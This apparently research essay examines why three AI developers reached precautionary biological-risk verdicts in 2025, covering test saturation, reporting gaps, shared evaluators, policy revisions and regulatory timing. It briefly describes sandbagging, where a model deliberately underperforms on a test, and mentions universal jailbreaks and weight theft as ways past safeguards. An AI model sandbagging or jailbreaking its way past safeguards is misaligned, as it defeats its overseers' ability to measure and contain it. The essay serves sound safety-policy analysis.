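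### Why weak evidence can justify precaution

On 13 June, Epoch AI published a review of eight developers by Anson Ho and Arden Berg. They found biological risk evaluations from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, but none from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. They counted ten evaluations for Claude Opus 4, five for Gemini 2.5 Pro and four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

Ho and Berg gave more weight to the VCT than to the other common benchmarks because it tests practical knowledge relevant to creating viruses. The errors in ProtocolQA, by contrast, are artificial, and a real attacker could look up the correct protocol. They also took seriously the sceptical objections that written tests cannot measure hands-on skill and give little indication of whether someone could get access to a well-equipped laboratory. But they were unsure how much either barrier would hold back an attacker,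 since experts do not treat hands-on skill as the main obstacle and many people already have access to laboratories.

Outside reviewers concluded that the existing tests did not provide strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but judged Anthropic "largely justified" in applying ASL-3. These conclusions are consistent because the tests could no longer show that the models were safe either.

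An invented example makes the logic clearer. Suppose that, before testing, there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. A dangerous model passes a certain test 95% of the time, and a harmless one passes it 40% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous drops to

(0.2 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 2%

This is low enough that a developer might reasonably clear the model. If the model passes, the chance becomes

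(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.4) ≈ 37%

A model that passes is still more likely to be harmless than dangerous, so passing is not strong evidence of danger. But few people would ignore a 37% chance that the model would give novices serious help with a biological weapon.

If general progress made harmless models pass 90% of the time, a pass would leave the chance that a model is dangerous at about 21%, almost where it started. The test would be saturated, so the decision would depend mostly on what the developer believed beforehand. Ho and Berg thought that the danger was plausible and the remaining uncertainty large, which is enough to justify precaution under a rule that requires proof of safety. Peppin and colleagues could accept the same test results and still object to the rule.

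Epoch AI's endorsement covered only Anthropic, because OpenAI and Google had not yet reached their verdicts. Ho and Berg called much of the published testing opaque and said outsiders had to take the companies' results on trust.

### What outsiders could check

Reed and colleagues measured this lack of detail by scoring the reports on Claude 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, a checklist for reporting tests of chemical and biological knowledge. Its criteria include whether a developer explains how it graded answers, how humans performed and what result would change its conclusion. Two analysts scored most of the tests independently, the team settled disagreements, and the companies had a chance to object.

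The reports on o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cover models that OpenAI and Google had cleared, which makes them useful for judging what changed afterwards. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 criteria for any single test, including those it met only partly. OpenAI met 11 of 20 for ProtocolQA, and Google met at most 5 of 19 for any test. None of the three published an example question or full details of how it tried to get the model's best performance.

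Some omissions affected how alarming the results looked. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The virology comparison is rough because the humans faced a harder format than the model. Still, readers of Google's report could not have known that a model the company had cleared was already performing at about expert level.

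OpenAI's choice of format may have hidden progress. It used an easier version of the VCT, in which the model picks a single correct answer, and o1 and o3 both scored 59%. On the harder version, SecureBio later found that o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. Because OpenAI's virology test had missed that improvement, ChatGPT agent's flat score on it is weaker evidence against a jump than it first appears. SecureBio's 15 hard VCT questions, which both o3 and ChatGPT agent failed, are still some evidence against a dramatic improvement.

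STREAM doesn't cover uplift trials or expert red-teaming, so much of the evidence behind the verdicts lies outside this comparison.

### Shared testers and test sets

The companies drew on a small group of suppliers.

| Supplier | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | VCT, long virology tasks, creative biology questions | Virology questions, testing of ChatGPT agent | Early version of the VCT |
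| Gryphon Scientific, later part of Deloitte | Grading of the planning trial, knowledge questions, red-teaming | Long-answer questions, tacit-knowledge questions | None disclosed |
| FutureHouse, a research organisation | Four parts of LAB-Bench | Rewritten version of ProtocolQA | Three parts of LAB-Bench |

Deloitte bought Gryphon Scientific in April 2024, and Peppin and colleagues noted that Gryphon had been involved in three of the four studies they reviewed. Gryphon's expertise therefore contributed to some of the most reassuring early evidence and to Anthropic's later verdict. This makes it less likely that the firm simply tended to find danger, though its influence on each result is unclear.

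SecureBio lists Meta and xAI, as well as the three companies, among the developers that have cited its tests in model reports or risk policies. Cost is probably one reason. SecureBio estimates in *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* that building a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars and that a large trial with human participants costs millions. A developer can avoid much of that expense, and the work of recruiting dozens of virologists, by using an existing test. SecureBio (2026) also announced contracts to provide biological tests for the European Commission's AI Office and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

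The outside reviewers overlapped too. Justen helped write the VCT before using it to compare models. Seth Donoughe of SecureBio co-wrote the VCT, the forecasting survey and STREAM, and Luca Righetti co-wrote the survey and STREAM. Epoch AI thanked Donoughe, Righetti, Justen, Götting and another VCT author for comments on its review. These publications are therefore less independent of one another than one might assume from their number, though such overlap is normal in a small field and does not make the work wrong.

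The companies also shared some ideas about how to interpret results. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Reed and colleagues cite a 2025 Forum report when they suggest that performance below human experts can serve as a natural threshold for ruling out risk. If developers apply that threshold to the same tests, they lose this reason for clearing their models at about the same time.

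The verdicts may have fallen within a few months of each other because the companies' best models had similar scores and many of the tests they shared could no longer show that a model was safe. This cannot explain the exact dates, because each company cleared a model whose scores had already passed the experts'. Release schedules and evidence specific to each company must explain those. The three companies might also have reached this point together without sharing any tests, because their models were improving at similar rates.

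Shared sources also make agreement between the companies less informative. Suppose each verdict alone would double the odds that models of this generation can give novices serious help. Starting from a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, three independent verdicts would raise the odds to 8 to 4, a 67% chance. If all three rested on the same evidence, the odds would rise only to 2 to 4, a 33% chance. The correct figure lies between these two. If the VCT exaggerates how useful a model would be to a novice, for example, it skewed all three verdicts in the same direction. Anthropic's planning trial and Google's expert survey are more independent, because they depended less on shared question sets.

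## How the companies' written rules placed the burden of proof

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which reached the precautionary verdicts of 2025, used many of the same tests, but each judged the results under its own policy. METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared early versions of these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). It reported that sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to test their models for severe risks, and that only these three had already published detailed policies.

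All three companies had revised their policies by then. If a company had lowered its threshold or started requiring itself to prove safety, that change alone might explain its verdict. The table compares the old and new rules.

| Policy | Who gets help | To do what | Compared with | What the company must show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Anyone, probably non-state attackers first | Deliberately cause a catastrophe | Search engines and textbooks | After a warning sign, that the model is not close to dangerous |
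| Anthropic, October 2024 to May 2025 | People with basic STEM backgrounds | Obtain, produce or deploy CBRN weapons | Online resources of 2023 | That the model is sufficiently far below the threshold |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | People with basic training in a relevant field, or experts | Create a CBRN threat, or a new kind of threat for experts | Existing resources, with no date | No fixed burden, but a forecast of High also counts |
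| OpenAI, April 2025 | People with a basic relevant technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats | Tools of 2021 | No fixed burden |
| Google, May 2024 | Non-experts, or experts | Develop known biological threats, or new ones for experts | Other means | No fixed burden |
| Google, February 2025 | Actors with few resources | Cause a mass casualty event | A world without generative AI | No fixed burden, but an alert leads to closer assessment |

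By 2025, all three companies compared their models with a fixed point in the past. OpenAI's argument that small gains add up therefore applies to all three.

In its first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic (2023) explicitly left other companies' language models out of the baseline to avoid a "race to the bottom". Its later definition is less clear because Anthropic did not say whether "2023-level online resources" include ChatGPT, which people were already using in 2023.

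### Anthropic's rule from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic originally relied on tests meant to detect warning signs before a model became dangerous. It planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, an estimate of training computation that also counts improvements in algorithms. It planned to set the tests to trigger while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from being dangerous.

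Suppose a model would become dangerous at an effective compute of *D*. The tests should then trigger from *D*/6 upwards. If a model passes just below that point, Anthropic tests it again by the time its effective compute has quadrupled:

4 × *D*/6 = 2*D*/3

The tests trigger while a model still needs at least 1.5 times as much effective compute to become dangerous. If everything went to plan, Anthropic would therefore be acting on models that were not yet dangerous.

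Anthropic's 2023 rules required it to activate the ASL-3 security measures or pause training if a test gave a warning sign. It could replace a test it thought too cautious, but only after confirming that the model did not pose the danger being tested for and was not close to posing it. Anthropic therefore had to show that a model was safe, but only once a test had given a warning. It had not yet written the biological tests, and it acknowledged "fundamental uncertainties and disagreements about every layer" of the problem.

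In October 2024, Anthropic removed the condition. Its new policy required the company to make an affirmative case for keeping a model under ASL-2 whenever that model needed full testing. The company had to show that it had identified the main threats and that its tests gave "strong evidence that the model does not have the requisite skills". It also had to show that researchers with an attacker's resources could not get enough useful help from a version without safety training, and to forecast how much the results might improve before the next round of tests. If it could not make this case, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold".

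In a footnote published seven months before it launched Opus 4, Anthropic described the situation it would face with that model. It wrote that, for a substantial period, models might be "not demonstrably close to the Capability Threshold" while the company was still "unable to rule out the risk to our satisfaction". It would then choose to apply the stronger safeguards. Anthropic therefore did not invent this reasoning to fit Opus 4.

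The revision made the burden of proof heavier, but it also gave Anthropic's executives more say over what would meet it. Anthropic stopped specifying tests in its policy because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. It also dropped the sixfold buffer, explaining that the science of evaluation could not support such a precise figure. On a web page about the policy's history, Anthropic (2026) says that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish that buffer. Under the new rule, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the case for safety is strong enough.

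Anthropic kept the same biology threshold when it revised the policy in March and May 2025. The wording contains an ambiguity that was already there in October 2024. In the main text, the threshold covers help to create or obtain weapons *and* deploy them, while the full definition in the appendix covers help with obtaining, producing *or* deploying them. A model that helped only with acquisition could therefore reach the threshold under the appendix definition but not under the main text. Anthropic's planning trial was about acquisition, so its results carry more weight under the appendix definition.

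Anthropic also described its obligation loosely. Its policy requires ASL-3 if the company fails to make the case for ASL-2. Yet when it launched Opus 4, Anthropic wrote that it had "not determined" whether the model required ASL-3, and that it was still evaluating whether the standard was "truly necessary". This is consistent with the policy if "required" refers to the model's real ability, which was unknown. The launch statement could also mean that Anthropic had not finished the assessment and applied ASL-3 voluntarily in the meantime. The model would get the same safeguards under either reading.

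### An amendment eight days before launch

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it launched Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which protects a model's weights from theft. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run it without the company's safeguards. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered. It now excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" insiders, whom Anthropic defined as people who have persistent access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access.

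Anthropic called this "a minor revision". It argued that the danger from biological weapons comes mainly from many people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak is more likely to cause this than theft. A universal jailbreak is a method that reliably gets past a model's safeguards. Anthropic added that few employees could steal a model. The argument is plausible but incomplete, because a single thief could also give many people an unguarded model by publishing the weights.

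The amendment changed what Anthropic had to do to meet the ASL-3 standard, not whether Opus 4 needed it. Anthropic was already preparing to use ASL-3 for its next top model, so it had an obvious reason to check which requirements it could meet. The timing suggests it adjusted the standard with the launch in mind, although it may also have found the old exclusion too narrow on the merits. Either way, the amendment made a precautionary verdict easier to carry out but did not strengthen the case that the model was dangerous.

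### OpenAI's two definitions of High

OpenAI changed its definition of High more than Anthropic changed its threshold. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), a model reached High if it could either help people with basic training, such as an introductory university biology course, create a CBRN threat or enable an expert to develop a new one.

In April 2025, OpenAI made its High threshold harder to reach. Helping experts develop new threats no longer counts towards High. It counts only towards Critical, and only if the threat is "highly dangerous". OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological weapons out of the categories with formal thresholds.

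The new baseline made the risk threshold easier to meet. In 2023, OpenAI had defined its lowest risk level by comparing a model's help with existing resources such as textbooks and search engines, without giving a date. By 2025, someone could have argued that existing resources included ChatGPT. OpenAI ruled this out by setting the baseline at the tools available in 2021, the year before it released ChatGPT. The rest of the wording about novices changed little, from "meaningfully improved assistance" to "meaningful counterfactual assistance".

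OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the revision as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". The framework's change log does not mention the removal of the expert route from High. Zvi's commentary, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, warned readers not to rely on the log because it was incomplete.

OpenAI also changed what it would do when it was unsure. Under the 2023 version, OpenAI would stop deploying a model that had reached High, or was "forecasted to reach" High, until it had reduced the risk. A qualifying phrase, "by the time we hit 'high' pre-mitigation risk", makes it unclear whether a forecast alone could delay a launch. OpenAI released deep research under this version with a Medium rating, even though it expected its models to meaningfully help novices in the near future. It evidently did not think a forecast about later models applied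 to the current one.

The 2025 version has a weaker provision. It requires OpenAI to start working on safeguards if a model appears likely to cross a threshold, "even if a formal capability determination has not yet been made", but it does not require OpenAI to classify the model as High.

OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests. These are scores that suggest a model may have reached a capability threshold. The framework does not list the scores, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis, notes that the framework does not discuss the details of the tests. When a model scores high, the Safety Advisory Group still weighs all the evidence and can find that the model has crossed the capability threshold, find that it has not, or ask for more research.

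None of these three options matches the decision on ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI treated as High without finding that it had crossed the threshold. The decision did not break OpenAI's rules, since OpenAI wrote only that the group's next steps "can include" these options, but the framework did not require it either. OpenAI came closest to a general rule when it called its test results a lower bound on ability and promised to account for that uncertainty, without saying how.

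OpenAI's rules were more specific about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. If OpenAI cannot overcome the problem, it may have to use "a conservative upper bound" of what the model would have scored otherwise. This puts the burden on the company to prove safety, because it would then have to assume the worst result it cannot rule out. OpenAI did not apply this rule to ordinary uncertainty about biology.

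### Google's alert and what it requires

When Google DeepMind announced its first framework in May 2024, it treated severe biological risk as a problem for the future. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) wrote of risks "beyond those posed by present-day models". Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* quotes the company making the same point. Less than fifteen months later, Google could not rule out that Deep Think had reached a level that posed such a risk.

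Google DeepMind's 2024 framework was narrower than OpenAI's. Its entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, is *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024), which lists its domains as biosecurity, autonomy, cybersecurity and machine learning research. *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework* notes that Google covered only biology, while OpenAI covered all chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It calls biology the more frightening risk because of how it scales and how easily AI might help.

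By February 2025, Google had widened the domain to CBRN and changed the definition. The new definition covered actors with few resources instead of non-experts, and mass casualties instead of biological threats in general. Low-resource actors and non-experts only partly overlap, since a trained biologist working alone might have few resources and a wealthy group might have no biologists.

Google's alert threshold, like Anthropic's original warning sign, should trigger before a model is dangerous. Once that sign appeared, Anthropic's 2023 policy required it to confirm that the model was not close to being dangerous before it could carry on as before. Google, by contrast, has to assess the model more closely and draw up a response plan, but it does not have to assume that the model has reached the CCL.

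An alert gave Google a reason to investigate Deep Think but did not determine what Google should do if the investigation was inconclusive. Google chose to write a safety case anyway. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* lists no new version between February and September 2025, so the same version covered both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Deep Think.

### Swapping the rules

One way to test whether the revisions mattered is to apply the old rules to the 2025 results and the 2025 rules to the earlier models.

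| Test results | Rule applied | Actual verdict | Likely verdict under that rule | Does it flip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic, September 2023 | ASL-3 as a precaution | ASL-3 | No |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic, October 2024 | ASL-3 as a precaution | ASL-3 | No, the biology rule is the same |
| ChatGPT agent | OpenAI, December 2023 | High as a precaution | High or Medium | Left to discretion |
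| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Google, May 2024 | Alert reached, CCL left open | Early warning likely if the concern was biology | Left to discretion |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Anthropic, May 2025 | ASL-2 | ASL-2 | No, the biology rule is the same |
| o3 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Not High | High or not High | Left to discretion |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google, February 2025 | Alert not reached | Alert reached or not | Left to discretion |

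The last two rows involve no real swap, because OpenAI and Google had already judged these models under their 2025 rules. The rows still show that either company could have reached the opposite verdict without breaking its rules.

Under the 2023 rule, Opus 4 would almost certainly have triggered a conservative test, because it beat expert virologists and scored above the rule-out line on both long virology tasks. Anthropic could then have avoided ASL-3 only by confirming that the model was not close to dangerous, and the red-teamers' findings would have made that very hard.

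Under the 2023 rule, Anthropic might have had to act three months earlier, on Sonnet 3.7. That model had also beaten the virologists, and Anthropic saw a "substantial probability" that its successor would need ASL-3, so it would have been difficult to argue that Sonnet 3.7 was not even close to the danger. The outcome depends on which biological tests Anthropic would have chosen, but this counts against the idea that it tightened its rule to reach the verdict on Opus 4.

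The old OpenAI rule is harder to apply to ChatGPT agent. The expert route would probably not have led to High, because outside testers had found no significant help of the kind it required. The novice route would have raised much the same question as it did in 2025. But OpenAI's June forecast that upcoming models would reach High would have given the company a written reason to act before it had definitive evidence.

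For Deep Think, the answer depends on whether Google's experts were worried about biology or about chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, which Google did not disclose. The 2024 framework would have covered a problem in biology, but it had no level for the model to reach in the other three areas.

These comparisons are approximate, since a company working under a different rule would have run different tests. For example, OpenAI's 2023 framework includes a hypothetical scorecard in which undergraduates try to write instructions for making a biological agent, some with only a search engine and others with GPT as well. If OpenAI had run such a trial on ChatGPT agent without its safeguards, it would have had much more direct evidence about novices.

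No verdict clearly depends on a company having revised its policy. Anthropic's rule largely determined the outcome once the company concluded that it could not clear Opus 4. OpenAI and Google could have reached either verdict under both their old and new policies, so the policies' wording cannot explain why the two companies became more cautious in the summer of 2025.

### Why tests show safety more easily than danger

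Nobody can ethically test whether a model helps novices make a biological weapon by having them try, so developers measure parts of the task, such as knowledge, planning, troubleshooting and harmless laboratory work. These proxies provide better evidence of safety than of danger.

Let *H* mean that a model can give novices serious help with a weapon, and let *P* mean that it passes a test of some ability that such help requires. Then:

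If *H*, then *P*. Therefore, if not *P*, then not *H*.

Passing a test does not show that a model can provide serious help, because the model may still be unable to help with another essential stage. Suppose serious help requires ten abilities and developers can test seven of them. They can clear a model that fails any one of the seven tests, but a model that passes them all may still lack one of the other three abilities.

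A model's failure on a test proves it safe only if the tested ability is necessary for causing harm and the user can't get it elsewhere. A model that cannot read figures, for example, might still be dangerous if the user can describe them to it. The testers must also have drawn out the model's best performance, or the failure may be falsely reassuring.

Rule-in cutoffs, like the one Opus 4 passed, can provide some evidence of danger. Controlled trials of harmless laboratory work can come closer to the real task, and OpenAI lists them among the studies it may use to examine a model further. But anyone can still dispute such results by pointing to an untested stage, such as acquiring a dangerous agent or releasing it.

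The burden of proof is very important because a company's threshold describes a complete harmful act, while its tests cover only parts of one. A company that must show danger before acting may therefore never have to act, whereas one that must show safety has to act once it no longer has convincing evidence that the model would fail.

Saturation can turn "safe" into "unknown" without any discovery of danger. An ordinary gain can be enough, as in the invented example of six releases.

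To return a model to "safe", a developer would need new evidence, such as a harder test that the model fails. That test would have to measure an ability that an attacker needs, and fewer such tests remain as models improve. But a developer that keeps replacing tests its models pass with tests they fail could go on declaring the models safe long after they become dangerous. Anthropic's 2023 rule partly guarded against this by requiring the company to confirm that a model was safe before writing a new test.

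### Was this how the policies were meant to work?

Someone could object that a verdict based on outdated tests is better evidence about the tests than about the model. A developer might reach "unknown" only because it had not paid for better tests. The public could then mistake inadequate testing for a finding about AI, as some readers of the Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent announcements did.

Defenders can reply that a rule-out policy is supposed to work this way. The glossary of Anthropic's policy defines the ASL-3 Standard as safeguards for when a model "cannot be certified as ASL-2 appropriate", which does not require anyone to have found danger. Such a rule also gives the company a good incentive to develop tests that show its models are safe, because it can then avoid unnecessary safeguards. If poor testing instead allowed a company to release models without safeguards, it would benefit from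 knowing less.

This reply is strong for Anthropic, which had described the situation in writing before it arose. It is weaker for Google, which designed its alert to trigger early but had not committed to safeguards whenever it was unclear if a model had reached the CCL. It is weakest for OpenAI, whose written policy left the burden of proof unsettled and whose decisions on o3 and ChatGPT agent are hard to attribute to a single fixed rule.

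Anthropic's policy still left it considerable freedom, because the company itself judges whether the risk has been ruled out. On the day it applied ASL-3 to Opus 4, it cleared Sonnet 4 under the same rule despite two inconclusive virology scores.

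## Regulation, reputation and commercial interest

OpenAI and Google could have reached either verdict under their written rules, so outside pressure may have influenced which one they chose. The timing looks suspicious because lawmakers in Brussels, Sacramento and Albany were working on rules for advanced AI in the summer of 2025, and Google released Deep Think one day before new European duties took effect. But regulation can explain the verdicts only if a company stood to gain from a cautious finding about biology.

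### What governments asked for

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable and to monitor how close their models came to those thresholds. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) describes the promises as voluntary and does not mention biology.

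Governments were more specific the next day. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations and the EU agreed that a model could pose severe risks if it meaningfully helped non-state actors make or use chemical or biological weapons. They planned to develop shared thresholds but did not set any. Each company still set its own threshold and decided what to do when the evidence was unclear.

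The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, went further by requiring developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), these duties applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only a year later for new models and two years later for existing ones. Developers could show that they complied by signing a voluntary code of practice, published on 10 July.

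*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks among the risks that every signatory must assess. A signatory must consider whether its model significantly lowers the barriers for malicious actors. It may release the model only if it judges the risk acceptable with a safety margin, which must account for uncertainties such as tests that fail to draw out the model's full ability. This release rule is close to the one Anthropic already had, and stricter than anything OpenAI or Google had written down. Signatories must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which their reasoning would no longer hold, a description that Reed and colleagues had found missing from all three companies' reports. But CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that each company still chooses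 how much risk is acceptable, provided it decides in advance.

Two state bills were pending in the United States. The stricter one, *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (State of New York, 2025), banned large developers from deploying a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, including from a biological weapon. The bill covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train their most advanced models. It set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Gounardes (2025) announced its passage on 12 June in *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*. It became law in December, and a later bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces its text.

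California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. Its sponsor, Scott Wiener, then proposed that large developers publish their safety protocols, as Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmaker Pushes AI Firms to Release Safety Policies* (2025) reported on 9 July. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) calls this a "light-touch approach". The new bill covered expert-level help with biological weapons but set no standard for a developer's safety plan. On 16 July, the day before OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, the committee considered amendments that would make developers disclose when a model exceeded the developer's own capability thresholds. Newsom signed the bill in September, and Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives its effective date as 1 January 2026.

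Federal policy required less of developers. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) warned that the most powerful models might soon pose new risks in areas including biological weapons, and told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate those models in partnership with their developers. The commerce secretary had restructured the AI Safety Institute into CAISI in June 2025, according to the House Science Committee's *AI Action Plan Hearing Charter* (2026). Hopkins's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* (2025) describes CAISI's evaluations as based on voluntary agreements. The plan's firmest biosecurity requirement applied to institutions with federal research funding, which would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders and customers.

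| Date | Event | Effect on developers at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2024 | Seoul commitments | Voluntary promise to set thresholds |
| March 2025 | Third draft of the EU code | None yet |
| **22 May 2025** | **Anthropic launches Opus 4 under ASL-3** | |
| 12 June 2025 | New York Senate passes the RAISE Act | None yet |
| 8 July 2025 | California lawmakers amend SB 53 | None yet |
| 10 July 2025 | Final EU code | Voluntary |
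| **17 July 2025** | **OpenAI treats ChatGPT agent as High** | |
| 23 July 2025 | US AI Action Plan | Voluntary testing by CAISI |
| **1 August 2025** | **Google leaves the CCL open for Deep Think** | |
| 2 August 2025 | EU duties begin to apply | Binding, but not yet enforceable |

### Whether the rules can explain the verdicts

Regulation is least likely to explain Anthropic's verdict. Anthropic launched Opus 4 three weeks before the New York vote and seven weeks before the final EU code. It could have anticipated the duties, since the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) already contained 16 commitments for developers of the most powerful models. But Anthropic had adopted its rule for uncertain cases in October 2024, when the chairs who drafted the code's safety chapter had barely started work. They recalled on artificialintelligenceact.eu that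 the Commission had appointed them only nine months before they finished.

OpenAI reached its verdict a week after the code came out. A company about to sign the code had reason to start leaving a safety margin, and OpenAI had not settled in its own framework what to do in uncertain cases. The code may plausibly have influenced how OpenAI treated doubt. But OpenAI had been forecasting a High model since February and had built most of the safeguards by June, so the code could have affected the last step at most.

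Google's timing is the most striking but may be the least significant. The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) gave 1 August as the date for naming the code's signatories, and Google released Deep Think that day. Because the launch came before 2 August, the Commission would presumably treat Deep Think as an existing model and be unable to enforce the rules against it until August 2027. That would have been a reason to launch on 1 August, but it would have applied equally if Google had cleared the model.

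Regulatory events were also so frequent that summer that a coincidence was likely. Of the 92 days from June through August, 55 were within a week of the New York vote, the California amendments or hearing, the EU code, the Action Plan, the list of signatories or the start of the EU duties. A launch on a random day would therefore have had about a 60% chance of looking connected to regulation, and two independent launches would have had about a 36% chance of both looking connected.

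The EU's duties apply to models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, regardless of any precautionary verdict, so a developer has to assess such a model even if it doesn't think the model is dangerous. CSET's examples of such models include Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had left under ASL-2. Signing the code also brought benefits that did not depend on any finding about biology. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as signatories.

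The state bills created mixed incentives. The California amendments would have required extra disclosure from developers whose models exceeded a threshold, which gave developers a reason to find that their models did not exceed it. The New York bill held a developer responsible for harm caused by someone else only if, among other conditions, the misuse was reasonably foreseeable. A company that had publicly warned that its model might help novices would find it harder to argue that an attack was unforeseeable, but strong safeguards would make it easier to argue that the company had acted reasonably. The bill may therefore have made safeguards more attractive and published warnings riskier.

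The companies gave reasons other than regulation for their decisions. Anthropic cited practice and readiness as its two reasons for deciding in advance to protect its next top model. Nolan reported that Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, said publicly that releasing ChatGPT agent without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". Barak cited the company's own tests and the views of outside experts. These statements are only weak evidence about motive, because a company has little to gain from telling the public that it acted out of fear of regulators. Still, linking a verdict to a particular law would take evidence from inside a company, which the dates cannot provide.

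### Criticism, praise and the example of rivals

Reputation could have mattered even without new laws. Perrigo noted that Anthropic judges its own compliance with its policy and would face no outside penalty for breaking it, except possible damage to its reputation. The same was true of OpenAI and Google.

Google had already suffered such damage after launching Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March without a model card, the report in which developers describe a model's safety tests. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, argued that this broke promises Google had made to the White House in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US nonprofit, said companies that could not meet such basic commitments were "releasing models too quickly". Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute said nobody would rush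 a car or plane to market and look into its safety later. Google replied that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming".

The complaint was about missing information, so Google could answer it by publishing its results, whatever they were. In June, two months after the article, Google published results for Gemini 2.5 Pro and cleared the model. Public criticism had not made the company more cautious about biology by then. It may have encouraged Google to report its doubts about Deep Think more openly, but that would better explain why Google disclosed the doubts than why it had them.

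Each verdict could also have put pressure on the next company. Once Anthropic had protected Opus 4 as a precaution, a rival that released a similar model without such protections might have looked careless. Anthropic welcomes this effect and says its policy has started a "race to the top" in safety. Praise for cautious companies would add to the pressure. Teran held up OpenAI's decision as an example for the industry and wanted such caution to become "standard practice".

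The dates provide limited support for the idea that rivals' verdicts influenced each company's own. Google cleared Gemini 2.5 Pro 26 days after Anthropic's verdict, so one rival's example was not enough to change its mind. It reached its verdict on Deep Think 15 days after OpenAI's, when two rivals had acted. The second example may have made a difference, but Google also had new findings from its expert survey. OpenAI had first called its models "on the cusp" three months before Anthropic acted, so it did not get the idea from Anthropic. Anthropic going first may still have made the High label less embarrassing for OpenAI.

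Caution did not reliably win good publicity either. On the day Anthropic announced its ASL-3 safeguards, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused the company of weakening its promises. Nolan's article on ChatGPT agent, a product meant to book restaurants and make slides, began with its everyday uses and added that it might, "just maybe, build a biological weapon".

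### Marketing and regulatory advantage

A sceptic can still argue that the companies had a commercial reason to exaggerate their warnings. Calling a model dangerous implies that it is powerful, and investors and customers may remember the power more than the danger. Warnings may also persuade lawmakers to pass rules that large companies can afford to follow but small competitors cannot.

The verdicts were oddly modest for marketing, because all three companies reported their models' weaknesses in biology alongside the warnings. A company trying to impress people with its model's biological power could have left these results out, since no law required it to publish them. Still, most people see only the headline, so the modest details do not prove that a company had no interest in the publicity.

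Barak also answered the objection that biological risk "is not real" because models only repeat what anyone could find with a search engine: "That may have been true in 2024 but is definitely not true today." Barak reasoned that the materials for biological weapons are easier to get than those for nuclear ones, so security depends more on the scarcity of knowledge and laboratory skills, and a model without safeguards could supply some of the missing knowledge. Barak's contrast between 2024 and "today" is a claim that the evidence had changed, and it goes further than OpenAI's system card. The best support for that claim would have been a trial in which novices used the model without safeguards, but OpenAI had not published one.

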